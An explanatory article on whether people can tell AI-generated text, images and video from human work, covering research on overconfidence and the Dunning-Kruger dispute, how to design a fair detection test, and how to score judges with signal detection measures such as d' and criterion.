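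Students who studied for five minutes were the most overconfident and the least interested in further information. In the first experiment, they were also 9 percentage points less accurate than students with no preparation, which accounts for more than half of the difference in overconfidence between the two groups. In the second experiment, the groups were about equally accurate, but the five-minute group was still the most overconfident. The same students took part in both experiments in one session, so the second result is not an independent replication.

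Formal teaching doesn't necessarily correct overconfidence. Dunning and his colleagues asked students finishing a course on psychology and law whether they knew certain concepts, some of which the researchers had made up. The course had taught the students what a concept in that field sounds like, and in the 2025 talk Dunning reported that 83% claimed some knowledge of the invented ones, far more than in a comparison class.

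In AI detection, Xue and colleagues found that people who used more AI tools were both better at judging videos and more overconfident. This is consistent with a beginner's bubble, but the team questioned each person only once. To find a bubble, researchers would have to follow novices as they learn.

### Moore and Healy's model

The same person might overrate her score and underrate her rank, which none of the causes so far explains. Moore and Healy offer a model in which both errors follow from a lack of information. It applies just after a test, when a person has a feeling about how it went but hasn't seen the results.

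A person's score, *X*, is the sum of *S* and *L*. *S* is the average score of everyone who takes the test, which is high when the test is easy. *L* is the amount by which her score differs from that average because of skill or luck. Her gut feeling about her score, *Y*, equals *X* plus an error, *E*. Before the test, she expects the average score to be *m* and has no reason to think she is better or worse than anyone else.

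If she combines what she expected with what she felt, in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes, her estimate of her own score is

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *Y*, where *w* = Var(*E*) / (Var(*S*) + Var(*L*) + Var(*E*)).

Var stands for variance, a measure of how uncertain she is about each quantity. Her estimate of another person's score has the same form, but the weight on her earlier expectation is larger:

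*u* = (Var(*L*) + Var(*E*)) / (Var(*S*) + Var(*L*) + Var(*E*)).

The extra Var(*L*) is there because her own result is only indirect evidence about other people. If the test felt hard, it may have been hard for everyone, or she may have had a bad day. (The printed article uses the larger weight for a person's own score as well. That must be a slip, since someone who knew her score exactly would then still misjudge it.)

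Suppose the three variances are equal, so that *w* is one third and *u* is two thirds. A reader expects people to get 70% of a set of essays right, and she is exactly average. Her gut feeling happens to be accurate.

| Essays | Everyone's average score, including hers | Her estimate of her own score | Her estimate of other people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than expected | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| As expected | 70% | 70% | 70% |
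| Easier than expected | 85% | 80% | 75% |

On the hard essays, she overestimates her score by 5 points and wrongly thinks she did worse than others. On the easy ones, she underestimates her score and wrongly thinks she did better than others. She makes these errors without reasoning badly or flattering herself, because her estimates of her own score and other people's both move towards the 70% she expected. Her estimate for other people moves further because she knows less about them.

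Moore and Healy don't claim that people carry out these calculations. The errors go in the same direction as long as people's estimates fall between what they expected and what they experienced.

They tested the model on 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University, each of whom took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. Participants assigned a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more money when those probabilities were accurate. The average score was 8.86 on easy quizzes, 5.92 on medium ones and 0.71 on hard ones. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own scores, and these estimates averaged 8.64, 5.93 and 1.50. The model correctly predicted the direction of these errors and of participants' errors about their rank.

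Earlier studies had found similar errors in how people rank themselves. People tend to place themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, college students gave themselves an average 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, although the average should have been about 50%.

The video data give some support to one part of the model, the idea that people only partly notice how difficult a task is. Participants got 65.9% of the entertainment clips right but only 57.8% of the environmental ones, such as footage of hurricanes and wildfires. Their average certainty fell much less, from 64.1% to 62.1%, so they were a little underconfident about the easier clips and overconfident about the harder ones.

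The results on rank fit Moore and Healy's basic model less well. The model predicts neither overplacement nor underplacement when a test is about as hard as people expect. Participants predicted their average score almost exactly, so the clips were about as hard as they expected, yet participants overplaced themselves.

This doesn't refute the model, because participants gave their predictions before the first clip, when they had no experience of the test for the model to work on. Moore and Healy's basic version assumes that people start out expecting to be average, but they note that this assumption isn't essential. The model also works if people start out believing they are better than average, though it can't explain where that belief comes from. Selective memory may be one source, since people remember many of the times they caught AI output and hardly any of the times other people did.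 Xue and colleagues asked participants to estimate their scores and ranks again after the last clip. Those answers would test the model better, but the article analyses only the earlier ones.

Xue and colleagues also found that people who overestimated their scores tended to overplace themselves, with a correlation of 0.78. This is compatible with Moore and Healy's finding that the two errors go in opposite directions, because Moore and Healy compared easy tests with hard ones, whereas Xue and colleagues compared people who took the same kind of test. Some of the correlation is automatic because both measures subtract a person's actual result, so an unlucky score raises both.

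### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

Moore and Healy's model treats everyone alike, but a more famous theory says that the least skilled people are especially bad at judging themselves. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported four studies in which people took tests of humour, grammar and logic and then estimated their score or rank. The lowest-scoring quarter greatly overestimated themselves, while the highest-scoring quarter slightly underestimated themselves. This pattern became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and researchers have since found it in many other areas. In a study of about 1,100 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology that Dunning described in his talk, those who got Ds and Fs on the exam thought they had earned a B or B minus.

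Kruger and Dunning argue that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it. Someone who can't write a grammatical sentence can't see that her own sentence is ungrammatical. By this reasoning, a person who can't hear what is wrong with a cloned voice can't tell when she has missed one. The explanation is plausible, but researchers disagree about whether the four-group comparison is evidence for it.

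McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, set out the objection, which goes back to Krueger and Mueller (2002). Researchers use the same test score to sort people into groups and to calculate how far each person's estimate is off, so any luck in the score affects both. Someone who scores badly through bad luck falls into the lowest group, and the same bad luck makes her estimate look too high. This is an example of regression to the mean. Whenever two measures are imperfectly related, people with an extreme result on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

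Regression to the mean alone would make the top group underestimate itself by as much as the bottom group overestimates itself. The graph becomes lopsided when people also tend to think they are better than average. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody has any insight into their own skill and everyone claims to be at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose real average is about the 12th or 13th percentile, will seem to overplace itself by more than 50 points. The top quarter, at about the 87th or 88th, will seem to underplace itself by about 22. The weakest people will look the least aware of their own skill, even though every group is equally unaware.

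The video study comes close to this extreme because its four groups claimed similar ranks. The lowest group overestimated its rank by 47 points, and the highest underestimated its rank by 23.

According to McIntosh and Della Sala, Burson and colleagues tested the objection in 2006 by making a quiz harder. People became pessimistic about their rank, and the pattern reversed, with the worst performers judging themselves fairly accurately and the best performers being far too modest. If lack of skill prevented people from judging themselves, a harder quiz should not have made the weakest group look so perceptive. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) came to a similar conclusion about self-rated intelligence, after checking whether low scorers were especially inaccurate with methods that don't rely on the four-group graph.

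Dunning rejects the charge. He said in his talk that critics overlook an established literature on correcting for noise, and that researchers have studied the effect with noise in mind. The most detailed reply comes from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), who repeated the grammar and logic tests with large samples and compared mathematical models of the two explanations. Their results best fitted the model in which low performers were worse at telling whether an answer was right.

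The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a 2019 experiment that McIntosh and Della Sala describe, people pointed at dots that flashed on a touchscreen and rated their performance after every attempt. Less accurate people had less insight into which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then gave those people bigger dots and the accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. The less accurate people still had less insight, but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others did. So poor skill may well go with a lack of such insight without causing the overestimation in the famous graph. Pointing at dots is very different from judging essays, and McIntosh and Della Sala ask whether the result extends to intellectual skills.

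For AI detection, part of this is unavoidable. If a judge is purely guessing, chance decides which of her answers are right, so self-knowledge can't make her more confident in those than in the wrong ones. But she can still know that she is guessing and give every answer a confidence of 50%. The four-group graph can't show whether people are calibrated in this way.

### How much is luck: a rough calculation

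Xue and colleagues published enough detail to estimate roughly how much luck contributes to the pattern in their data. The calculation below is not theirs.

If everyone had the same 62.5% chance of judging each clip correctly, their scores on 18 clips would still differ, with a standard deviation of the square root of 0.625 × 0.375 / 18, or about 11.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 13.7 points. Squaring both gives variances of about 130 and 187, so luck could account for roughly 70% of the variation in scores. The remaining 30% reflects lasting differences between people, which would carry over to a second test of the same kind. This share is the test's **reliability**, about 0.3.

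If people took the test again, their scores would therefore be only about 30% as far from the average. The lowest group scored 45%, which is 17.6 points below average. On a second set of clips, we would expect it to score about 57%, or about 5 points below average. Before the test, its members had predicted a score of 59%.

| Clips right (of 18) | Score | Expected score on a retest | Predicted score | Overestimation against the score | Overestimation against the retest |
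|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 45% | 57% | 59% | +14 | +2 |
| 10–11 | 59% | 61% | 61% | +2 | 0 |
| 12–13 | 69% | 64% | 64% | −5 | 0 |
| 14–18 | 82% | 68% | 64% | −18 | −4 |

Most of the lowest scorers' apparent overconfidence disappears when we compare their predictions with how they would probably do next time. The gap is then only about 2 points, down from 14 when we compare their predictions with the test that put them in the lowest group.

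Individual predictions were still poor. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.13 between predicted and actual scores. Even with luck removed from the scores, the errors in people's predictions of their underlying accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 19 points. But some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, and the errors were not concentrated among the weakest performers.

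Overplacement holds up better. If ranks are treated the same way, the lowest group would be at about the 39th percentile on a retest, compared with the 59th it claimed, and the highest group would be at about the 62nd, compared with the 67th it claimed. Every group would then overplace itself, by 5 to 20 points, whereas the unadjusted ranks showed overplacement at the bottom and underplacement at the top. This fits the idea that people started with a general belief that they were better than average.

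The formula treats all clips as equally hard, which is its main simplification. In a pilot test of the clips that Xue and colleagues selected, accuracy ranged from 25% on the hardest to 88% on the easiest. When a set mixes easy and hard items, luck affects scores somewhat less than the formula implies, because most people get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. Allowing for the full spread of difficulty in the pilot raises the reliability to about 0.38. The lowest group's expected retest score is then 56%, and its overestimation is 3 points. The conclusion is about the same, but both figures are still estimates because nobody was retested.

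Researchers who have every participant's individual answers can do better by splitting the test in two. They could group people by their scores on the odd-numbered clips, then compare each group's prediction with its accuracy on the even-numbered ones. Bad luck on the odd clips would still put someone in the lowest group, but it wouldn't affect the score used to judge her prediction. Both halves need the same mix of AI and human items and about the same difficulty. Repeating the analysis with the halves swapped and averaging the results also helps.

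Nine clips are too few to sort people reliably by skill, so many would end up in the wrong group, and the groups would differ less in skill than their names suggest. Only a longer test would fix this. Splitting the test also can't explain why someone's prediction was wrong. That would require a confidence rating for each answer.

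## How to turn a claim into a fair test

A careless test can make a poor judge look skilled, or the reverse, and most testing mistakes happen before the judge sees the first item.

### Write the claim down

Suppose a history teacher says, "I can always tell when a student has used ChatGPT." Nobody could check this as it stands, because it leaves open what kind of essay she means, which model wrote it and how much help counts as use. She and a tester might agree on this version:

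> I will read 40 history essays of 400 to 600 words, written at the level of a 17-year-old. Each has an even chance of coming from a student or from one of three current chatbots, which we have named. Without being told who wrote them, I will classify at least 85% correctly and flag no more than one in ten student essays as AI-written.

They also need to agree beforehand on a score that would refute the claim. Treating anything under 85% as a failure would be too strict, because a teacher who is right 85% of the time in the long run would still get fewer than 34 out of 40 on about four tests in ten by chance. She would get fewer than 30 right only about 3% of the time, so counting a score below 30 as a failure is reasonable for a test of this length.

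The tester should choose the test conditions as carefully as the scoring method. A teacher normally knows her students' earlier work. If her claim depends on that, the tester should let her see samples of it, and the human-written essays in the test must come from those students. The time allowed can also affect the results. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment on images, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, and found that people recognised 72% of AI images after seeing them for one second and 82% after 20 seconds.

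Some people claim to notice AI output without looking for it, which is a different skill from identifying it when asked. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested both skills with real and faked speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Participants who were asked whether each video was fabricated caught 72% of the deepfakes with computer-generated voices. Another group, asked only what came to mind after each clip, voiced suspicion about 32% of these deepfakes and 6% of the real videos, though some may have had doubts they didn't mention. A test of whether someone notices AI videos while scrolling therefore shouldn't mention AI at the start, and it will work only once per person.

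If the teacher does badly and then complains that the essays were nothing like her students' work, she and the tester didn't agree on enough beforehand. The tester can show her a few sample essays that won't appear in the test, so that she can object before taking it.

### Find items of known origin

The AI items are the easy half. The tester makes them for the test and saves the prompt, the name of the model, the date and every output. Human work comes from several kinds of source, none of them ideal:

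| Source of human writing | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Texts published before 2022 | Capable chatbots weren't yet in wide use | The subjects and style may have aged |
| New texts written under supervision | Current, with almost certain origin | Slow and costly, and people may write differently when watched |
| New texts with a recorded drafting history | Current, and written in normal conditions | The writer could have typed out a chatbot's answer |
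| Recent texts whose authors deny using AI | Easy to collect | The denial doesn't establish ground truth |

For photographs, Kamali and colleagues confirmed details such as the creation date, the photographer and the publisher.

Tests usually take their human samples from old texts, but the age of those texts can reveal that people wrote them. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, point out that human text from before 2022 is increasingly outdated, while nobody can be sure that more recent text is human. They trained a program that estimates how much of a collection AI has written, using scientific abstracts from 2010. They then ran it on abstracts from 2020, when the true share was presumably close to zero. The program estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences. Ordinary changes in scientific writing over those ten years had inflated the estimate.

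A human judge could benefit from the same confusion. If every human essay dates from 2015 and every AI essay from this year, someone who can only tell old writing from new will get a perfect score. Including a few new human texts written under supervision can catch this. If the judge flags those as AI much more often than the old ones, she is probably responding to age. *TRIG* (2026), a study of realism in generated images, used a similar check with two sets of real photographs. Participants should find the two sets indistinguishable, so a strong preference for either would point to unreliable or biased judging.

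An old date doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as detectors and had to exclude some supposedly pre-2022 web text because it came with AI-written summaries or looked like machine-translated spam. A printed copy or an archived version of the page is safer than the live one.

### Decide what to do with mixed work

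A tester who includes texts written partly by humans and partly by AI has to define AI writing, and researchers' definitions conflict. Desai and colleagues counted any human text edited by a chatbot as AI writing, although the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. Because the two definitions give some texts different labels, Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on edited texts.

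A forced choice between two texts can't test whether judges can spot AI if both writers used it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned half of them that a detection tool would scan their work. Judges then saw two pieces at a time and chose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had used AI. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, slightly more often than chance would explain. The warning apparently changed something that readers could sense, but no pair had a right answer, so the result can't show whether they can spot AI.

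A graded label avoids this. Desai and colleagues recorded separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose, and a tester can do the same, with a grade for the wording:

| Grade | Who produced the wording |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person, without AI |
| 1 | A person, and AI corrected the spelling and grammar |
| 2 | A person, and AI then rephrased much of it |
| 3 | AI, from a prompt or notes |

If the paragraphs of a text were produced in different ways, each needs its own grade. *MixDetect* (2026) criticises existing detectors for giving a single label or score to a whole text.

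The simplest two-way test uses only grades 0 and 3. The tester can add a separate batch of grades 1 and 2 and report how often the judge answers "AI" at each grade. The judge may well do worse on this batch. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI editing leaves a less consistent mark on style than AI writing does. But if the teacher's school bans all AI help, a corrected essay counts as AI, and she should say so before the test.

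### Match the two sets

Apart from origin, the AI and human items should be as alike as possible. Xue and colleagues' study of short videos is a good model. They used 21 everyday topics, each with one AI clip and one human-made clip, and trimmed the human footage to the length of the AI clips. They removed the sound because Midjourney's clips were silent and other AI clips often had sound that didn't fit the picture. Before the main study, they tried 58 candidate clips on 100 people and dropped those that were far too easy or too hard, or that drew odd patterns of answers. This kind of matching limits the conclusions, since a test without sound can't support a claim about videos with sound.

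For text, the tester can give a chatbot the title and word count of each human piece and ask it to write a new piece, much as Russell and colleagues did with articles in 2025. The tester should then put both versions in the same font and layout, but keep anything the writer chose, such as a dash or a cheerful ending, because it is part of what the judge claims to recognise.

A fair test should leave out dates. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that Desai and colleagues tested, sometimes cited a date before 2022 as proof that a text was human. On human texts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it did this. In a separate check, changing every year to 2026 altered very few of its verdicts, so the dates may not have caused the errors. But dates are easy to remove, and a human judge might rely on them more.

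Even a careful tester can leave clues to an item's origin that have nothing to do with spotting AI. The 2024 AI Art Turing Test had several. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, 11,000 people classified 50 pictures as human or AI-made, with a median score of 60%. One human picture contained accurate symbols from the fantasy game Warhammer, so fans could tell that a person had made it.

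The mix of styles caused a bigger problem. All but one of the Impressionist pictures were AI-generated, and most participants took each of these for human work. Most also thought the one real Impressionist painting, a Gauguin, was AI. They tended to judge digital art as AI too. A different selection of styles could therefore have changed the median score even if people's skill stayed the same. The remedy is to balance AI and human items within each style, not just across the whole test.

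Judges can also infer the answer to one item from other items in the test. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) generated AI images from the captions of real photographs. He acknowledges that someone who sees two similar pictures may infer that only one is real. Xue and colleagues prevented this by never showing the same person both versions of a topic.

A famous image can also give away the answer. Kamali and colleagues let participants mark images they had seen before and excluded those answers, about 2% of the total. Participants most often marked a real portrait of Martin Luther King Jr.

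To check for giveaways, the tester can show a third person only the titles, lengths and layout of the items and ask which are AI. If that person does clearly better than guessing, they have found a difference that the tester needs to remove.

### Choose the generators, and don't hand-pick the results

People who say they can spot AI output usually mean output from the AI that others are using now, but published tests often use older models. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) used texts from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and *When fakes feel real* used faces from StyleGAN2, which dates from around 2020. Their results may not apply to newer generators.

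A test should include the generator named in the claim and at least two current ones from other developers. The tester should record the exact versions and count the correct answers for each separately. If the judge catches nearly everything from one model and little from another, an overall score will mostly reflect how many items came from each. The prompts also matter because a student who asks for "an essay" may get text that is easier to spot than a student who asks for an essay in the style of a tired teenager.

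The tester then has to decide which outputs to use. Choosing the most convincing ones makes the test much harder. For the AI Art Turing Test, the organiser rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided most images in the familiar style of the generator DALL-E. He also avoided human pictures containing text or complicated poses, which would have been easy to recognise as human at the time. He notes that these choices made the test unrepresentative of a world where many AI images have obvious faults. The 60% median measures how well people did after he had removed most of the easy clues.

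Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of selection directly in the experiment that Kellogg Insight described. They generated more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and chose 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance. Participants recognised 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs. These figures exclude images that more than 90% of people classified correctly. This second round of selection removed 68 AI images but only four photographs.

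The team then took 39 of the chosen AI images and generated at least 11 new images from each one's prompt, without discarding any. The chosen images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, 37% of answers about the chosen image were right. Among 12 new images from the same prompt, 42% of answers were right for the most convincing, 59% for the middle of the range and 83% for the least convincing.

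The effect was largest for the hardest images. When 30% to 50% of people had recognised the chosen image, accuracy on its replacements was 31 percentage points higher on average. Some of that is regression to the mean, but selection also mattered, because the chosen image was harder than the average of its replacements for 35 of the 39 prompts.

Hand-picking is sometimes fair. Pavão kept only the most realistic of several Midjourney images, and people got 54% right across the AI images and real photographs. He argues that people who post AI portraits also choose the best of several attempts. For ordinary student essays, the first output is a better choice. In either case, the tester should choose the selection rule in advance, such as "the first output" or "the best of four", and keep the rejects so that others can see how strict the selection was.

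### Show items one at a time or in pairs

In a single-item test, the judge sees one text and answers "AI" or "human". In a paired test, she sees one of each and says which is AI. Psychologists call this two-alternative forced choice, and *TRIG* traces it to Gustav Fechner's work in the 1860s. Paired tests are good for finding out whether people can perceive any difference at all, because the judge doesn't have to decide how suspicious a text must seem before she calls it AI.

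A reader's score on pairs of essays doesn't measure how well she judges essays one at a time, as people usually do. Suppose she rates how artificial each essay seems from 0 to 10 and flags anything above 5. She gives an AI essay 9 and a human essay on the same topic 7. Shown both together, she correctly picks the first as AI. Shown one at a time, she flags both and wrongly accuses a student. If she rated every pair this way, she would get them all right but have a false alarm rate of 100% on single essays.

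A judge with the same skill also tends to score higher on pairs than on single items. In the standard model of such judgements, suspicion varies from item to item but is higher on average for AI items. In that model, a judge who gets 69% of single items right, with no bias towards either answer, would get about 76% of pairs right.

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tried both formats on 46 Polish participants with a background in cognitive or computer science. They got 75% right on pairs and 46% on single pictures. She suggests that comparison let them look for the "less ideal" picture. The size of the gap is unreliable, however, because she used only five pairs and three single pictures, all of them different. One pair set Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* against an AI version, and 93.5% of participants got it right, possibly because many knew the painting. Without that pair,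 the paired score falls to about 71%.

A teacher's claim that she can spot AI-written essays should be tested on one essay at a time, because when she marks an essay she has no second version to compare it with and no guarantee that exactly one of the two is AI. Testing with pairs suits an unusual claim, such as being able to tell which of two translations a machine produced.

The tester must also decide whether to accept "undecided" as an answer. *TRIG* notes that accepting it gives a truer picture when people can't see a difference, but that those answers then drop out of the comparison. Requiring both an answer and a confidence rating keeps every response in the comparison and still records uncertainty, since a judge who is guessing can put her confidence at 50%.

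### Set the base rate

An even split between AI and human items is usually best because it measures the hit rate and the false alarm rate about equally well. With only two AI essays among 40, the hit rate would depend on two answers, though such a mix may be more realistic. After a test with an even split, the tester can work out what both rates imply for a setting where AI is rare.

About 98% of the news texts Loth and colleagues used came from AI, and they didn't tell participants this. They report that people couldn't reliably tell AI from human writing, but with so few human texts, the comparison depends heavily on which ones they chose.

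The mix of real and fake items can also change how people answer. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, studied identity-document checkers, who tend to miss more fakes when fakes are rare. Groh and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed some participants 4 fake speeches out of 20 and others 16 out of 20, without telling them the number. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but those who saw mostly fakes did 7 percentage points better on the real speeches and 6 points worse on the fake ones. They may have expected a more even mix and limited how often they answered "fake".

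Telling people that fakes are present affects their answers too. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched four real videos and one deepfake. Those who got no warning were no more likely to report something unusual than people who saw only real videos. Of those warned that at least one video was a deepfake, only 21.6% picked just the deepfake, and nearly half picked more than one video.

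A judge who is told only that some items are AI has to guess how many to expect, and one who is told the exact number can adjust her last few answers to make the total fit. Tossing a coin to decide whether each item will be AI or human avoids both problems. The judge knows that each item has an even chance of being AI, and she can't use her earlier answers to predict the next one.

### Shuffle, blind and withhold the answers

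The tester should shuffle the items and replace revealing file names with numbers. The judge must not see the answer key, and nobody who knows it should sit with her, because a glance or a pause can reveal an answer. She must also work without AI tools, because if she pastes the essays into a chatbot, the test measures the chatbot's skill instead of hers. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged almost no human ones.

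She should get no feedback until the end, because it could teach her to spot fakes during the test. When Groh and colleagues told participants the answer after each speech, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per item, or about 4 points over 32 speeches. In two later experiments without feedback, they found no significant improvement. Those experiments used different fakes, so feedback may not fully explain the difference. Kamali and colleagues also gave answers after each item, and acknowledge that people may have learned during the test. A clear rise in accuracy from the first half to the second may mean that she was learning too.

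A fall in accuracy may mean that the judge is tired. Loth and colleagues saw accuracy improve over the first 15 to 20 texts and decline after about 30. Half their participants judged 12 or fewer, so the decline reflects only the most persistent participants. Short sittings are still a sensible precaution.

Anyone planning a retest should save half the items for it. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a good design for this. The researchers split their images into two sets and gave half the analysts one set before training and the other set after it. The other half saw the sets in the opposite order, so that an easier second set wouldn't be mistaken for improvement.

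### Test yourself in an afternoon

This version uses short texts and needs one helper. It works best with subjects that don't go out of date, such as recipes, book reviews or childhood memories.

1. **Write the claim together.** Name the kind of text, the chatbots and the accuracy you expect. Agree on the score out of 40 that would prove you wrong. Write down how many you think you will get right and where you would rank among 100 people like you.
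2. **Collect human texts.** Your helper finds 40 pieces from before 2022, each on a different topic, that you are unlikely to have read.
3. **Toss a coin for each piece.** On tails, your helper keeps the human text. On heads, your helper gives its title, type and length to a current chatbot and keeps the first answer. Rotate between three chatbots and start a new chat each time.
4. **Make the texts look alike.** Your helper cuts each one at the end of a sentence after about 200 words, removes dates, names and links, and puts everything in the same plain format.
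5. **Hide the key.** Your helper shuffles and numbers the texts, sends the key to a third person and leaves the room.
6. **Judge the texts.** Put your phone away. Read 20, take a break and read the other 20. For each, write "AI" or "human" and how sure you are, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certain. Mark any text you recognise.
7. **Check the answers only when you have finished.** Leave out the texts you recognised, and lower the agreed score in proportion. Count your right and wrong answers separately for AI and human texts.
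8. **Keep the first result.** If you want another try, your helper needs to prepare new texts.

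## How to score the answers

Once the judge has finished, the tester needs to use the answer key to count how many AI items and how many human items the judge called AI. Accuracy alone can't separate the judge's skill from luck or a habit of answering "AI".

Accuracy depends on the base rate, so someone who answers "AI" every time scores 90% on a set that is 90% AI-generated. One remedy is **balanced accuracy**, the average of a judge's accuracy on the AI items and on the human ones. For this person it is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%. Kim and colleagues tested AI models on portraits, two thirds of which were AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled 87% of all the portraits as AI. It got about 75% right, but its balanced accuracy was 64%.

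Balanced accuracy can still understate skill. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for a balanced accuracy of 74%. By the standard model of such judgements, both are equally good at telling old faces from new, but the second person says "old" more readily.

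### Sensitivity and criterion

In that model, AI items seem more suspicious than human ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, and the judge answers "AI" whenever her suspicion passes a cut-off. **Sensitivity (d')** is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. **Criterion (c)** is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between those centres.

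Both come from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

On a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

In the first example, the essay reader's hit rate of 0.8 has a z of 0.84, and her false alarm rate of 0.4 has a z of −0.25. Her d' is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and her c is −(0.84 − 0.25) / 2, or about −0.29. A d' of 0 would mean she couldn't tell the essays apart. Her negative c means she leans towards answering "AI", while a positive c would mean she leans towards "human".

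You can check a spreadsheet with a worked example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). A hit rate of 0.92 and a false alarm rate of 0.44 should give a d' of 1.56 and a c of −0.63. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. The encyclopedia's tables also leave it out.

It is hard to judge from the number alone whether a d' of 1.09 is good. This table converts d' into the accuracy of a judge with no lean, on an even mix of single items and on pairs containing one item of each kind:

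| d' | Single items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

The formulas break down when a judge catches every AI item or never flags a human one, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The loglinear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of AI items and the number of human items, before the rates are calculated. Stanislaw and Todorov report that it works reasonably well, and that its advocates apply it to every judge, whether or not the rates are extreme. A more common but possibly less accurate method changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of items used to calculate the rate.

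With either correction, the highest possible d' depends on the length of the test, so comparing top scorers from tests of different lengths by d' is misleading. The best participant in Xue and colleagues' video study had a d' of 3.29, which is what the loglinear correction gives for a perfect score on nine AI and nine human clips. A perfect score on 20 of each would give 3.96.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

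Suppose two judges each read 20 AI essays and 20 human ones:

| | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious judge | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Trusting judge | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

The suspicious judge and the trusting judge are equally skilled and equally accurate, but the suspicious one would wrongly accuse five times as many students. A judge with the same d' and no lean would get 74% right, so leaning either way lowers their accuracy by four percentage points. If 90% of the essays were AI-written and the judges kept the same habits, the suspicious judge would get 86% right and the trusting judge 54%. If only 10% were AI-written, the two figures would be swapped.

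Test-takers with similar accuracy can also differ in skill. In the portrait test, Claude Fable 5 and people in their twenties had almost the same balanced accuracy (88.6% and 88.5%), but the model had a higher d' (3.41 compared with 2.33) and a strong bias towards answering "AI".

The difference between a judge's lean and her skill matters when deciding how to respond to a poor score, because lean is often easier to change. Stanislaw and Todorov describe research in which different instructions to jurors about reasonable doubt changed how willing they were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. A teacher who learns that her c is −0.64 can demand stronger evidence before flagging an essay. She will then make fewer false accusations but also catch fewer AI essays, and her d' will stay about the same.

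This all assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which "AI" and "human" answers alone can't confirm. If the widths differ, one person's d' can change with the cut-off. In Stanislaw and Todorov's invented ratings for one person, it ranges from 0.84 to 1.86.

If the judge has given a confidence with each answer, the tester can avoid the assumption:

1. Turn each answer into a suspicion score. "AI, 90% sure" becomes 90, and "human, 90% sure" becomes 10.
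2. Compare every AI item with every human item.
3. Work out the share of these pairs in which the AI item has the higher score, counting ties as half.

The result is called the area under the ROC curve. It is 50% for someone who can't tell the items apart and 100% for someone who always finds the AI item more suspicious.

### Could it be luck?

If the tester tossed a coin to choose the origin of each item, a guesser has an even chance of being right about each one, even if they always answer "AI". The number of right answers follows the **binomial distribution**, as does the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Twenty answers can be right or wrong in 1,048,576 patterns, and 21,700 of those have 15 or more right. A guesser therefore scores at least 15 out of 20 about 2.1% of the time. The Excel formula for this probability is =1-BINOM.DIST(14,20,0.5,TRUE).

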